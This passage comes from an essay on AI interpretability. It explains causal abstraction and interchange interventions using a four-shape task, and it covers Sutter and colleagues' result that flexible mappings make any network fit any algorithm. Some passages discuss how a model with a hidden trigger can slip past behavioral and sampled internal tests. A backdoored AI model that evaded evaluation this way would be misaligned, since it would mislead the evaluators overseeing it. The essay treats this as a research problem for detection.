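*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that two models with identical input-output behavior may use very different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. If their outputs matched on every possible input, the difference could never cause a failure in use, though it might matter once someone retrained or edited the models. In practice, "identical" means only that the outputs matched on the inputs tested, so the brittle model may still fail on others. Yet much outside evaluation of AI systems relies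 on outputs. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) reviews several evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. It finds that their reports describe what models do under test conditions and don't usually include internal evidence that others could reproduce.

### Swapping the insides of a network

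A higher-level account can also make claims about a network's internals without listing its weights. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe how to test such an account by intervention. They treat both the network and the simple algorithm that supposedly describes it as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. A behavioral description is the smallest possible model, with one variable for the input and one for the output. An algorithm adds variables that represent what happens in between.

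Their main example is a task with four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if the first pair and the second pair are alike in being matched or unmatched. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables:

- P records whether the first two shapes match.
- Q records whether the last two match.
- The answer is "true" if P equals Q.

To test whether a network works this way, researchers propose which of its units carry P. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activity of those units. Then they run it on another input, the base, and overwrite the same units with the recorded activity. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare its answer with the network's. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention.

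In the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, P is true and Q is false, so the answer is "false". In the source input square, triangle, triangle, triangle, P is false and Q is true, so the answer is again "false". If we replace the base's value of P with the source's, both variables are false and the algorithm answers "true". A network that uses the algorithm must therefore answer "true" after this replacement, although it answers "false" to both inputs without intervention. This case doesn't appear in any record of the network's ordinary behavior.

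The test requires much more than matching outputs. A behavioral test can cover all of the only 81 possible inputs, but there are 6,561 pairs of base and source for swapping one variable, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

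A network that has memorized the 81 answers can behave perfectly without implementing the algorithm. Suppose the proposed units store which input the network has received, and the later layers look up the answer from them. When we overwrite those units with their values from the source, the network gives the source's answer, whatever the last two shapes of the base are. This agrees with the algorithm only when Q has the same value in both inputs, which happens in 5 out of 9 swaps, or 56%.

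*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks (2021)*, an early statement of the method, stresses that it identifies what a representation encodes by its causal effects, so a pattern that accompanies P without influencing the answer doesn't count. However, a low score can also result from picking the wrong units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network with perfect behavioral accuracy that fails the test under one alignment. The remedy is to search for a rotation of the network's internal coordinates, since a variable may be spread across many units. Geiger and colleagues report that for a network trained on the shapes task, this search finds the algorithm, which is not apparent from the raw weights.

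A successful test supports something close to Woodward's conditional irrelevance inside a single network. The source and the base differ in many ways, and if the answer after each swap depends only on the value of P that was transferred, the other details of the swapped units make no difference. We can then describe the network by its algorithm and ignore those details, without showing that the network belongs to any class. The renormalization group, by contrast, describes what many systems have in common but leaves open which class a given sample belongs to.

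The test doesn't remove the problem of rare inputs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes an interchange accuracy of 100% to mean that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network. That is right if researchers try every swap, as they can with 81 inputs, but with a language model they have to sample. Ten thousand random swaps use 20,000 random inputs, which would still miss B's trigger with probability 0.82. Geiger and colleagues mention a stricter measure, which scores an account by its largest discrepancy instead of its average, but finding the largest requires an exhaustive search or a proof. Internal access can help researchers decide where to look. If they found units in B that play no part in the algorithm, they could search for inputs that activate those units, which they could not do with a list of correct answers.

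### When every algorithm fits

Under causal abstraction, whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm depends on how freely researchers may translate the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network maps perfectly onto any algorithm.

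They also demonstrate this experimentally. One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. With sufficiently flexible translations, they reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on untrained language models with random weights. On the shapes task, random networks scored over 80%. A flexible translation can therefore perform computation that the network itself does not.

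The result also affects the mechanists' standard, which asks that a model's variables correspond to parts of the mechanism. If any correspondence is acceptable, an untrained network meets this standard for every algorithm. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear correspondences, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues reply that this assumes networks encode information linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues also see no principled way to trade the accuracy of a correspondence against its complexity. But they found that the complexity needed for a perfect score falls during training, which suggests that a trained network comes to hold the variables in a simpler form.

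Physicists make a similar choice when they group spins into blocks, but they can check it, because different groupings should lead to the same exponents, which they can compare with experiment. Williams and colleagues don't expect a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose, so a researcher looking for triggers and one forecasting average loss may reasonably use different descriptions of the same network.
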